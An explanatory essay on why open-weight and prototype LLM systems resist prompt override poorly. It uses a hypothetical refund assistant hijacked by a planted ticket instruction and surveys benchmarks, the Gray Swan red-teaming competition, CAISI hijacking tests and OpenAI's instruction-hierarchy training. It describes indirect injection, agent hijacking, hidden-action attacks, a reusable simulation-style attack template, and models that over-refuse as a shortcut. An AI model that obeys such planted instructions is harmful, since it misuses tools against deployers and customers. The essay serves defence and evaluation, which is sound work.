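# Why open-weight and prototype LLM systems often lack protections against prompt override, and who bears the risk

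## What is prompt override, and where could protection against it sit?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that computes, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Companies turn such models into products by placing standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. The system prompt might restrict a chatbot to questions about train times or set its tone. The rest of the model's input comes from users, who type questions, and from software, which adds emails, web pages or database records written by other people. Prompt override happens when text from one of these sources causes the model to disregard instructions that should take precedence.

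Prompt override affects LLM products in general, but open-weight models and prototypes raise particular problems. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, other people can download and run, whatever its licence. A prototype is an application built to try out an idea, without the security review that people expect of a finished product. An open-weight model may resist override poorly because of how its developer trained it, or because whoever runs it left out the safeguards that a commercial service would add. A prototype may lack protection because nobody has added it yet. The two problems are separate but often occur in the same product, since anyone can build a prototype by running a downloaded model on a rented machine.

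### A refund assistant and the people around it

In a hypothetical case, a research lab trains a model and publishes the weights, which makes the lab the model developer. A two-person software firm downloads the weights, runs them on a rented server and writes a customer-support assistant around them. The firm is both the host (whoever runs the model) and the application builder. An online shop uses the assistant on its help desk, which makes the shop the deployer. A clerk at the shop is the user. Third parties, such as the shop's customers, never chose the assistant, but their money and data pass through it.

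The assistant has two tools, which are ordinary programs that the model calls by writing a request in a set format. One fetches tickets and order records, and the other pays refunds. The system prompt allows refunds only for returned goods and refers anything above £100 to a person. The clerk asks the assistant to work through the overnight tickets. One contains a complaint about a jacket and, further down, an instruction addressed to the assistant to refund the full £400 at once, although the jacket was never returned. If the assistant calls the refund tool, the ticket has overridden the shop's rules.

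### One sequence of tokens

Before the model processes the shop's rules, the clerk's request and the ticket, software joins them into a single string. It adds short markers that show where each message starts and what role it has (system, user and so on), then converts the string into tokens, which are numbered words or fragments of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running downloaded models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". The markers differ from model to model, and the guide gives an example of two models built from the same base model that use different ones. It also says that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse.

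OpenAI (2025) published the full format for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Each message opens with token 200006, followed by a header that names the role. Token 200008 separates the header from the content, and token 200007 closes the message. The five roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. What most people call the system prompt goes into the developer message. In the refund case, the sequence would hold the shop's rules under the developer role, then the clerk's request, then the assistant's call to the ticket tool, then the ticket under that tool's name. The instruction to pay £400 is in the ticket, so it would be correctly labelled as tool content, which has the lowest priority.

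This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. System instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank text that tools return. Nothing in the network's design enforces this order, and a role marker is just another token in the sequence. According to *LLMON* (2026), which proposes a new markup language for prompts, a transformer (the network design behind current LLMs) keeps roles apart only to the extent that the statistical patterns it learned in training do so.

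The arithmetic makes this concrete. Each position in a transformer's input gathers information from other positions through attention, which is a weighted sum. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split that sum in two for a position $c$ that affects a decision such as whether to call the refund tool:

$$\tilde h_c=\sum_{j\in T}\alpha_{cj}W_V h_j+\sum_{j\in U}\alpha_{cj}W_V h_j$$

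Here $h_j$ is the vector (list of numbers) that represents position $j$, $W_V$ is a matrix learned in training, and $\alpha_{cj}$ is the weight that position $j$ gets. $T$ is the set of trusted positions, such as the shop's rules, and $U$ is the set of untrusted ones, such as the ticket. The network processes both with the same matrix and adds the results. Training can reduce the ticket's share, but no component holds it at zero, and a model that gave the ticket no weight anywhere could not summarise it.

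Pant and colleagues then calculate how accurately any detector could tell, from the vectors alone, whether text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is $\frac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 when the distributions do not overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector still misclassifies one item in twenty. For single words some overlap is certain, because "refund" starts out as the same vector in the rules and in the ticket. For vectors deeper in the network, which also reflect context, the researchers assume overlap but do not derive it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of perfect protection from inside such a model, but it does not give a failure rate for a well-trained one.

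Measurements suggest that the overlap is large in practice. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then relabelled what users had typed in 200 real conversations as tool output and applied the classifier to four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. If the markers governed how a model represents text, the score for "user" should have fallen to about zero. It stayed between 76 and 88 per cent, so the models still represented text that sounded like a user's request as user text, despite the wrong label.

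The same classifier's scores predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make a model with tools leak a file, the success rate was 2 per cent for the planted commands that scored lowest as user text and 70 per cent for those that scored highest. A linear classifier is fairly crude, and larger models may represent roles differently, but the finding is directly relevant to the refund ticket, whose instruction reads much like something a clerk would type.

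The history of the markers makes this less surprising. According to Ye and colleagues, people first typed labels for the user and the assistant into their prompts by hand, so that the model would answer a question instead of just continuing it. Developers later replaced these labels with formal markers, and gradually came to rely on them to indicate which text the model should trust as well.

Models have also often failed to follow the ranking in practice. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models contradictory but harmless demands, such as at least ten sentences in the system message and fewer than five in the user's. When only one demand was present, the models met it 75 to 91 per cent of the time. When two conflicted, they followed the system message in 10 to 46 per cent of responses, depending on the model. Those models, which include GPT-4o, are now old, and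 developers have since trained newer ones on this kind of conflict, so the figures don't show how often current models fail.

A ticket writer might also try to forge the markers. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes one defense, which combines reserved tokens that ordinary text cannot produce with an explicit reference to which instruction the model should execute and on which data. This prevents forgery, but it does not by itself deal with text that sounds like the user without forging any markers, which is the weakness that Ye and colleagues measured.

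### Injection, hijacking and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is an attack that causes prompt override. It is direct if the attacker is the user and types the attack text, and indirect if the attacker hides that text in content the model reads. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for*; earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues planted text where a model would later retrieve it. In the Bing Chat sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, text on a web page could steer the model even when the reader could not see it.

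The refund ticket is an indirect injection because the attack comes from the customer, not from the clerk who prompts the assistant. If the shop put the same assistant in a chat window on its website, a customer who typed the same sentence there would be making a direct injection. The ticket is also a case of agent hijacking, because the assistant can pay out money. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses this term for indirect injections that cause a model with tools to take unintended, harmful actions.

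Override can happen without an attacker. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined that term, describes a demonstration chatbot that answered a question about the meaning of life in the character of a gerbil. The bot had retrieved the release notes for one of Willison's programs, which happened to include a sample prompt about a witty gerbil.

Jailbreaking instead targets the refusals that a developer builds into the model, such as a refusal to explain how to make napalm. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text with untrusted text. Someone who downloads a model, runs it with no system prompt and coaxes it past a refusal has jailbroken it but has not overridden any application builder's instructions. The refund ticket overrides the builder's instructions without jailbreaking the model, because it contains no forbidden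 topic and paying refunds is part of the assistant's job. Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap in products that keep their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can defeat those rules too.

The difference matters especially for open-weight models, because some people choose them to avoid refusals. These people still have good reason to want an email assistant that ignores orders from strangers, but Willison has seen some of them dismiss prompt injection as a censorship issue. How much harm an injection does depends on what the application can do. In a translation app, the sentence from the refund ticket might only produce a strange translation.

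### The NCSC's case against the SQL comparison

Prompt override looks very similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form and the website pastes it into its own command. The cure is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database engine can never execute the text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against expecting a similar cure for LLMs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that parameterised queries work because they enforce a distinction that database engines already make between commands and data. An LLM makes no such distinction, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Detecting attacks, training models to favour instructions over data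 and marking the data more clearly are all attempts to add one. David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

A model that only predicts tokens could still learn to produce replies that very reliably ignore orders in tickets, but it cannot guarantee them. Pant and colleagues' analysis supports the NCSC on this point for current designs. Their theorem does not apply to models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, to attention with a built-in barrier between the two, or to systems in which software outside the model decides what the tools may do. The first two need new kinds of model, but an application builder can adopt the third today.

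David C recommends a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The refund assistant fits because it is allowed to pay refunds and the person who wrote the ticket is not. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers an LLM "inherently confusable", so its owners have to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and should consider not using an LLM where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

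### Four places for protection

In the refund case, someone could have stopped the payment at any of four places.

The first place is training, which the model developer controls. A developer can train a model to give no authority to instructions in tool output, as OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes. This model-level protection is stored in the weights, so the two-person firm gets whatever resistance the lab trained into the model. The other three places provide system-level protection, which doesn't come with the weights.

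The next layer is the host's serving software, which turns messages into tokens. It can label the ticket as tool output rather than as part of the clerk's message or, worse, the system prompt. If a ticket contains text that spells out a role marker, the software can also keep that text from becoming a real marker. OpenAI notes that people who use gpt-oss through a ready-made host such as Ollama don't need to think about the format, while anyone who writes their own serving code has to reproduce it. Correct labels guarantee little, but a model can't use what it has learned about them if the host leaves them out. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reasonably treats them as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

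The builder is responsible for the application's design and permissions, and the deployer shares some of that responsibility because the shop decides which accounts to connect. David C puts the most weight on protections at this level, where ordinary code limits what the system can do regardless of what the model outputs. The refund tool could check the warehouse record itself and decline to pay for a jacket that nobody returned. Under a broader rule that David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model should have no more privileges than the author of the text it is processing. Customers cannot issue refunds, so an assistant handling a customer's ticket could not issue one either, though it could prepare one for the clerk to approve. Even then, the ticket might distort the summary the clerk relies on, a kind of manipulation that Greshake and colleagues described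 in 2023.

Filters and monitoring sit outside the model. One program can inspect the ticket before the model processes it, another can inspect the refund request before the tool executes it, and a person can review the logs afterwards. A commercial host may run filters as part of its service, but if the builder hosts the model, the builder or the deployer has to add them. David C distrusts lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly, but sees value in logging failed tool calls, which may expose an attacker who is still refining an attempt. Willison warns buyers that a filter a vendor trained on jailbreaks may catch the napalm recipe but miss an instruction that is harmful only in one particular application, such as the one in the refund ticket.

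How many of these places one party controls depends on how the system is deployed. A developer that hosts its own model controls the training and the serving software, and can filter everything that passes through. A developer that publishes weights controls only the training, and loses control of each copy once someone downloads it. In the refund case, two people with a rented server are mostly responsible for the other three places. Neither the clerk nor the customer whose order someone more ambitious might have named in the ticket controls any of the four.

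## Are open-weight models easier to override than closed ones?

Open-weight models are easier to override on average. In a large benchmark, a public hacking competition and two US government evaluations, they generally followed injected instructions more often than the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights and sell access. The two groups overlap a good deal, though, and some closed models did worse than most open ones. Publishing the weights can't be the direct cause of the gap, because the refund assistant's model would process the ticket the same way if the lab had kept its weights secret. The gap must come from something that tends to accompany publication, such as different training or the absence of a commercial host's filters.

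### Fixed tests on 32 configurations

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, is the broadest comparison. It contains 2,323 scenarios generated from templates, each with a conflict between two instructions of different rank. In 499 of them, the user challenges the system prompt, for instance by asking for a word it forbids. In the other 1,824, the user's request is harmless, but a tool's output contains an instruction the user never gave. Some of these planted instructions are trivial, such as a demand to answer in capital letters. Others would make the assistant buy a product or close other people's support tickets. One group of scenarios simulates a health support desk and puts the planted text in a ticket, much as in the refund case.

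A response passes if the model follows the higher-ranking instruction. The researchers ran every scenario five times on 32 configurations, 19 closed and 13 open-weight. A configuration is a model with a particular setting, so a model counts twice if they tested it both with and without reasoning (the working-out that some models write before they answer). Programs checked most responses, and a second language model judged those that had to be understood for meaning. The researchers compared 300 of that model's verdicts with human labels and found no disagreement.

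A model could pass many of these tests by refusing to do anything, so McCauley and colleagues checked 10,000 passes from the tool scenarios to see whether the model had also done what the user wanted. It had done so fully or substantially in about 96 per cent of them. They also ran 365 control scenarios without any conflict, and nearly all the models did well on these.

When users challenged the system prompt, the closed configurations followed it 88.7 per cent of the time on average, and the open-weight ones 78.6 per cent. When tool output challenged the user, the closed configurations followed the user 79.3 per cent of the time on average, and the open-weight ones 55.5 per cent. The open-weight configurations therefore failed about twice as often in the second situation, which is the one that matters for the refund ticket.

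The scores behind these averages vary widely. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning on, scored 93.0 per cent on the tool conflicts. Amazon's closed Nova 2 Lite scored 32.6 per cent, and the open-weight Qwen 3 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 5.4 per cent. Qwen passed at least 94 per cent of the controls, so it could do the tasks without interference. Gemma also scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the user conflicts, by 95.6 to 93.1 per cent. Across the 247 possible pairings of a closed configuration with an open-weight one, the closed one scored higher on tool conflicts in 191.

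Sorting the same scores by developer gives a clearer picture than sorting them by licence:

| Developer | Weights | Configurations | Average on tool conflicts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | closed | 6 | 96.5% | 90.6–100% |
| OpenAI (GPT) | closed | 10 | 78.1% | 46.4–97.2% |
| Google (Gemma 4) | open | 4 | 78.1% | 57.8–93.0% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | open | 2 | 64.8% | 57.7–71.9% |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | open | 2 | 61.3% | 56.7–65.9% |
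| xAI (Grok) | closed | 2 | 57.2% | 53.2–61.2% |
| MiniMax | open | 2 | 50.8% | 44.3–57.2% |
| DeepSeek | open | 1 | 33.7% | – |
| Amazon (Nova) | closed | 1 | 32.6% | – |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | open | 2 | 11.1% | 5.4–16.7% |

Google's open-weight Gemma models match OpenAI's closed ones on average, although the OpenAI group includes some small and old models. Without Gemma, the open-weight average falls to 45.5 per cent, and every remaining model comes from a Chinese company. Without Claude, the closed average falls to 71.4 per cent. A different choice of models could easily have produced a gap of ten points or forty.

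The overall score also combines failures of very different severity. Across all 32 configurations, models resisted planted instructions about language or layout only half the time, but they resisted unauthorised tool actions in 77.7 per cent of cases. Z.ai's GLM 5 scored 38.0 per cent on language and layout and 91.8 per cent on tool actions. For a shop worried about refunds, tool actions matter most. Closed configurations average about 86 per cent on these and open-weight ones about 65 per cent, so the gap between them is not only due to instructions about language or layout.

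A bigger limitation is that McCauley and colleagues used the same planted texts for every model and did not rewrite attacks that failed. They delivered each instruction in four ways, and the mean score fell from 75.4 per cent for the plainest version to 64.0 per cent for a version that asked the model to pause its current task. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, has reported that results from fixed attacks can be misleading. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose dramatically when CAISI wrote new attacks specifically for it.

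### A competition with human attackers

In 2025, the security-testing company Gray Swan AI held the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition in which people adapted their attacks as they went. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of text that an assistant would read, such as an email, a product review or a comment in a code file. The attacker could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to aim for. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the assistant took that action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

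Participants made 8,648 successful attacks, including at least one against every model. The attack success rate (successes divided by all attempts, including failed first drafts) ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. Kimi K2, which is open-weight, had a rate of 4.8 per cent.

Gemini did badly partly because some scenarios required the assistant to operate a computer by looking at pictures of the screen. Attackers succeeded against Gemini in 16.2 per cent of attempts in these scenarios, which three of the four open-weight models never faced because they couldn't process images. With ordinary tools, Gemini's rate was 8.9 per cent. Dziemian and colleagues say that it would still have ranked last without the computer-use scenarios, but by a much smaller margin.

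The Arena percentages can't be compared with the much higher failure rates in IH-Benchmark, because Arena participants were experimenting and most experiments fail. Another measure is the share of scenarios in which anyone found a working attack. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100 per cent on the tool conflicts in IH-Benchmark, which uses fixed texts, but persistent participants found a working attack against it in 13 of 37 scenarios. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, they found one in every scenario.

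#### Replaying the attacks on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 competing models and two others. Nearly every model faced the same set, which removed much of the randomness in who attacked what; models without vision got 2,449 of the attacks. In this test, 53 per cent of the attacks succeeded against the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B and 51 per cent against Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45 per cent, no longer stood out. The rate was 30 per cent for Kimi K2 and 2.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

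These rates are hard to treat as a fair ranking because of how the researchers selected the attacks. They took up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, but fewer attacks had succeeded against strong models, so only 44 came from Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 276 from Qwen3 VL. The researchers also kept each model's own attacks in its test, so a weak model faced many that had already succeeded against it.

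When replayed on the other models, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 1 per cent of replays. An attacker who beats the toughest closed model therefore has a good chance of reusing the attack elsewhere, but practising on a weak open-weight model is poor preparation for attacking Claude.

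Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, succeeded with only small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that it exploits a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. If they are right, open-weight and closed models share that weakness and differ in how well later training masks it.

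#### SecAlign-70B

Meta trained SecAlign-70B, one of the open-weight entrants, specifically to ignore instructions that appear inside data. If open-weight models lacked only this kind of training, SecAlign-70B should have finished near the top.

Dziemian and colleagues place SecAlign-70B among the open-weight models they describe as generally less robust. The replay set contains 217 attacks that had beaten SecAlign-70B, compared with 163 for GPT-5 and 44 for Claude Opus 4.5, although SecAlign-70B faced fewer scenarios than either. Since the researchers kept at most nine attacks per scenario, participants must have beaten SecAlign-70B in at least 25 of the 33 scenarios that need no images.

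That result is disappointing for a hardened model, but the hardening may still have helped. The competition did not include SecAlign-70B without its special training, so the results don't show how much the training helped. Its designers also had to start from an existing open-weight model, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can work on resistance throughout a new model's training.

### The US government's hijacking tests

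CAISI measured hijacking more directly in September 2025, when it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

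How serious a twelvefold difference is depends on the lower rate. Twelve times 1 per cent would be a moderate weakness, and twelve times 5 per cent a severe one. Daily Security Review's news report *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives absolute rates from one set of tests, in which DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none.

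The comparison is also between Chinese and American models, not strictly between open and closed ones. One of the American models, gpt-oss, was open-weight, but NIST's announcement doesn't include a separate hijacking result for it. If gpt-oss had resisted about as well as GPT-5, the finding would be mostly about DeepSeek rather than open-weight models in general.

Ten months later CAISI tested a much stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time, roughly level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave each model a simulated workspace and planted attacks in its emails, calendar events and documents. The testers had 31 publicly available attacks and used separate practice scenarios to find which worked best against each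 model for each malicious task. Even so, they never hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly writes new attacks and tests them on the target. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models (DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6) but fewer than the American closed models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one place to plant the text, with five runs, and CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models.

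The two reports suggest that the best open-weight models improved a lot between 2025 and 2026. As in Claude Opus 4.5's results, resisting known attacks was considerably easier than resisting an opponent who keeps trying. The 31 known attacks are public, so any developer can train against them, though CAISI does not claim that Z.ai did.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 a week after the date of the GLM-5.2 report. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI in testing it, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on what the model could do in cybersecurity tasks. Skill at those tasks doesn't show how easily a stranger's email can hijack a model, so the older results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 are a better guide to hijacking.

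### Size, age and reasoning

Perhaps open-weight models are simply smaller, older or tested with less time to think. Each of these plays some part.

Within a developer's own range, larger models resist override better. With the same reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano scored 53.6 per cent on IH-Benchmark's tool conflicts and the larger GPT-5 Mini scored 86.8. In the Arena, attackers succeeded in 1.3 per cent of attempts against Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, 1.0 per cent against the middle-sized Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 per cent against the large Opus 4.5. The pattern does not hold between developers. Gemma 4 31B, with 31 billion parameters, has a score 17 times as high as that of Qwen 3 235B, which has 235 billion. Nova 2 Lite's poor result may be partly because it is a light model, though Nova 1 Premier also did badly in the Arena replays.

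General ability does not explain much either. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a weak correlation of −0.31. With 13 models, that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on the science questions, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives this as a reason to publish security comparisons, because buyers can't infer a model's resistance to attack from its general ability.

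Differences in model age are a bigger obstacle to giving a single figure for the gap, because both groups are improving quickly. On tool conflicts, MiniMax's open-weight model rose from 44.3 per cent in version M2.1 to 57.2 per cent in M2.5, and Claude Sonnet rose from 90.6 per cent in version 4.5 to 99.2 per cent in 4.6. In the Arena replays, 16 per cent of attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing a closed model from March 2026 with an open-weight one from mid-2025 will therefore exaggerate the difference, and IH-Benchmark includes some pairings like this.

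But age can't explain all of the difference. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 33.7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.6 per cent, though both date from the second half of 2025. GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024, scored 61.7 per cent, well above the much newer DeepSeek.

Reasoning improves resistance to override in nearly every case. When McCauley and colleagues switched it on, Gemma 4 31B's score on tool conflicts rose from 77.7 to 93.0 per cent, and the smaller Gemma model's rose from 57.8 to 83.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.2 per cent without reasoning and 97.2 with it at the medium setting. Gemma 4 31B therefore trails GPT-5.4 by about four points whether both models use reasoning or neither does, a far smaller gap than the one between the group averages. Someone who downloads Gemma and turns reasoning off to save money also gives up a good part of its resistance.

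Grok 4.20 shows that reasoning does not improve resistance to every kind of override. Its reasoning version scored higher overall on tool conflicts than its non-reasoning version, at 61.2 per cent against 53.2, because it was much better at ignoring demands about language and layout. But on unauthorised tool actions it scored 46.2 per cent against the non-reasoning version's 82.3, so it would be the worse choice for a refund assistant.

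In the Arena, the organisers switched reasoning off for most models so that models without it would not be at a disadvantage. It stayed on for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi 30 per cent of the time with reasoning and 35 per cent without, so the setting probably made it look slightly more resistant relative to the GPT-5 models. A fairer comparison might have shown a wider gap between Kimi and the best closed models.

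### Filters, effort and interests

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report acknowledges that it tested closed and open-weight models under different conditions. The testers reached the closed American models through commercial services with system-level safeguards on, as an ordinary customer would. They ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on CAISI's own cloud servers with nothing added, as a self-hosting firm would if it took no further steps. The published results do not show how much of the closed models' advantage came from the safeguards and how much from the weights.

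The DeepSeek evaluation may have had the same asymmetry. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI tested all the models by running their weights on local machines, but this can be true only of the open-weight ones, since the public cannot download GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

Whether such a comparison is unfair depends on its purpose. CAISI's set-up is realistic for the two-person firm in the refund case, which has to choose between a service with filters and a model file without them. It is a poor test of whether open-weight developers train their models less well. The Arena is much better for that, because the organisers asked vendors to switch off any filters they ran by default. Claude and GPT models still did best, so filters cannot fully explain their lead.

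IH-Benchmark falls somewhere in between. McCauley and colleagues used the providers' ordinary services, where a filter could have improved the scores. But the Claude models and all the Chinese open-weight models ran on Amazon's Bedrock, so different hosting is less likely to explain the gap between them. Gemma, the best open-weight model, ran from compressed weights on a rented server.

Uneven effort is mainly a problem for the Arena. Participants could switch between models and scenarios, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity. A few skilled people concentrating on one model could have made it look weak. Dziemian and colleagues respond that most models attracted between 130 and 160 different attackers, and that attacks did not succeed more often on models with more attackers. They also hid the models' names, so participants could not deliberately target a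 company.

This accounts for the number of attackers, but repetition can still inflate the success rate. Participants who found a template that worked on a vulnerable model had good reason to reuse it with minor changes. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so each variation that worked counted as another success. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 jumped when participants discovered widely usable templates. Repetition has less effect on the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded, and on that measure too, Claude Opus 4.5 did best and DeepSeek V3.1 was among the worst.

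All the evaluators have an interest in the results. HiddenLayer and Gray Swan sell AI security and benefit when customers worry about it, but that gives them no obvious reason to favour closed models over open ones. Anthropic proposed the Arena competition, and its models came first. Meta and OpenAI also contributed, while the paper has no authors from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. However, SecAlign-70B did badly despite Meta's involvement, and the contest would have been difficult to rig because hundreds of strangers attacked models whose names they could not see. Dziemian and colleagues gave the contributing labs the attacks that had worked on their models, which the labs can now train against. The team publicly released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen and on no closed model.

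NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results is the most partisan of these documents. It quotes the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The factor of 12 therefore calls for some caution, especially as the attacks behind it come from CAISI's private test set. But CAISI's later report says a Chinese model resisted every public attack, a result that propaganda would be unlikely to include. HiddenLayer, which used different scenarios and had no such political agenda, also found DeepSeek V3.1 far behind the leading American models.

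These results don't separate the effect of the licence from the effect of the developer. Doing so would require an open-weight and a closed model from the same company, of similar age and tested in the same way. Google and OpenAI both make such pairs, but of Google's two families, McCauley and colleagues tested only Gemma, and Dziemian and colleagues only Gemini. For now, a model's developer predicts its resistance better than whether its weights are open. Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar view from the Arena data, where a model's family and training recipe seemed to matter more than its raw ability. Gemma 4 31B is fairly good evidence that a company can publish a model's weights and still make it hard to override with known attacks, so the low scores of Qwen and DeepSeek probably have more to do with what their developers trained for than with their open weights.

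## Why do some open-weight developers train less against override?

Developers can train a model to resist override, and researchers at OpenAI and Meta have published methods and data for doing so. The reasons some open-weight developers do less of this training are harder to establish, because their reports describe what they built and measured but rarely what they decided against.

### OpenAI's training recipe

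OpenAI researchers proposed training the instruction hierarchy into models in 2024. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a newer version in enough detail to follow step by step. They begin with a precise rule. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the responses that satisfy the $i$-th role, counting down from the system message. The model should narrow its options one role at a time:

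$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1}\cap C_i\neq\emptyset\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A role's instructions therefore count only if some response can satisfy both them and all higher-ranking instructions. In the refund case, the shop's rules forbid paying for the unreturned jacket, so the model should drop the ticket's instruction to do so. Read literally, the rule is fairly permissive. The model could send the order record to a new email address if a ticket contained that instruction and no higher role had excluded it. However, Guo and colleagues do test whether their trained model ignores malicious instructions in tool output.

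To construct conflicts, the researchers had a language model write task skeletons. Each contains a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message and a short Python program that grades the response. For example, if the instruction is never to reveal a certain PIN, the program checks whether the response contains it. The researchers tested each program on sample responses that should pass or fail, discarded the unreliable programs and reviewed the rest by hand.

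During training, a second model without safety guardrails writes the message that fills the slot. It tries the message on the model being trained, then revises it based on the program's grade. This repeats until the attacker ends the process or runs out of attempts. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks become harder to resist over time because the model being trained keeps improving.

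The training uses reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to each finished conflict, the program scores them, and an update to the weights makes the responses that obeyed the higher role more likely. Guo and colleagues also train the model on some ordinary work, such as writing and tool use, so that it doesn't get worse at it.

OpenAI gives three reasons why a simpler training recipe goes wrong. First, a model may fail a complicated task because it couldn't carry out the instructions, even if it ranked the roles correctly, and penalizing that failure doesn't train it to rank them better. Guo and colleagues therefore keep the tasks easy. Second, many conflicts between instructions are debatable, and a language model acting as judge can misgrade them, so they grade with short programs instead. Third, models find shortcuts, such as earning full marks for secrecy by refusing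 every request that mentions a password.

To keep the model from succeeding by refusing too readily, some tasks contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses. In one, the system message contains a password and a note that it isn't confidential. When the researchers left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent. A developer who looked only at robustness would have chosen that version, even though it did worse on tests for needless refusals (83.1, down from 95.0) and was less helpful in safety-related conversations (61.3, down from 77.3).

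The researchers applied the full recipe to GPT-5-Mini and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R:

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness, 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Success rate of human attackers who adapt (lower is better) | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
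| Avoiding needless refusals, tasks like those in training | 79% | 100% |
| Avoiding needless refusals, a different set of tasks | 91% | 90% |
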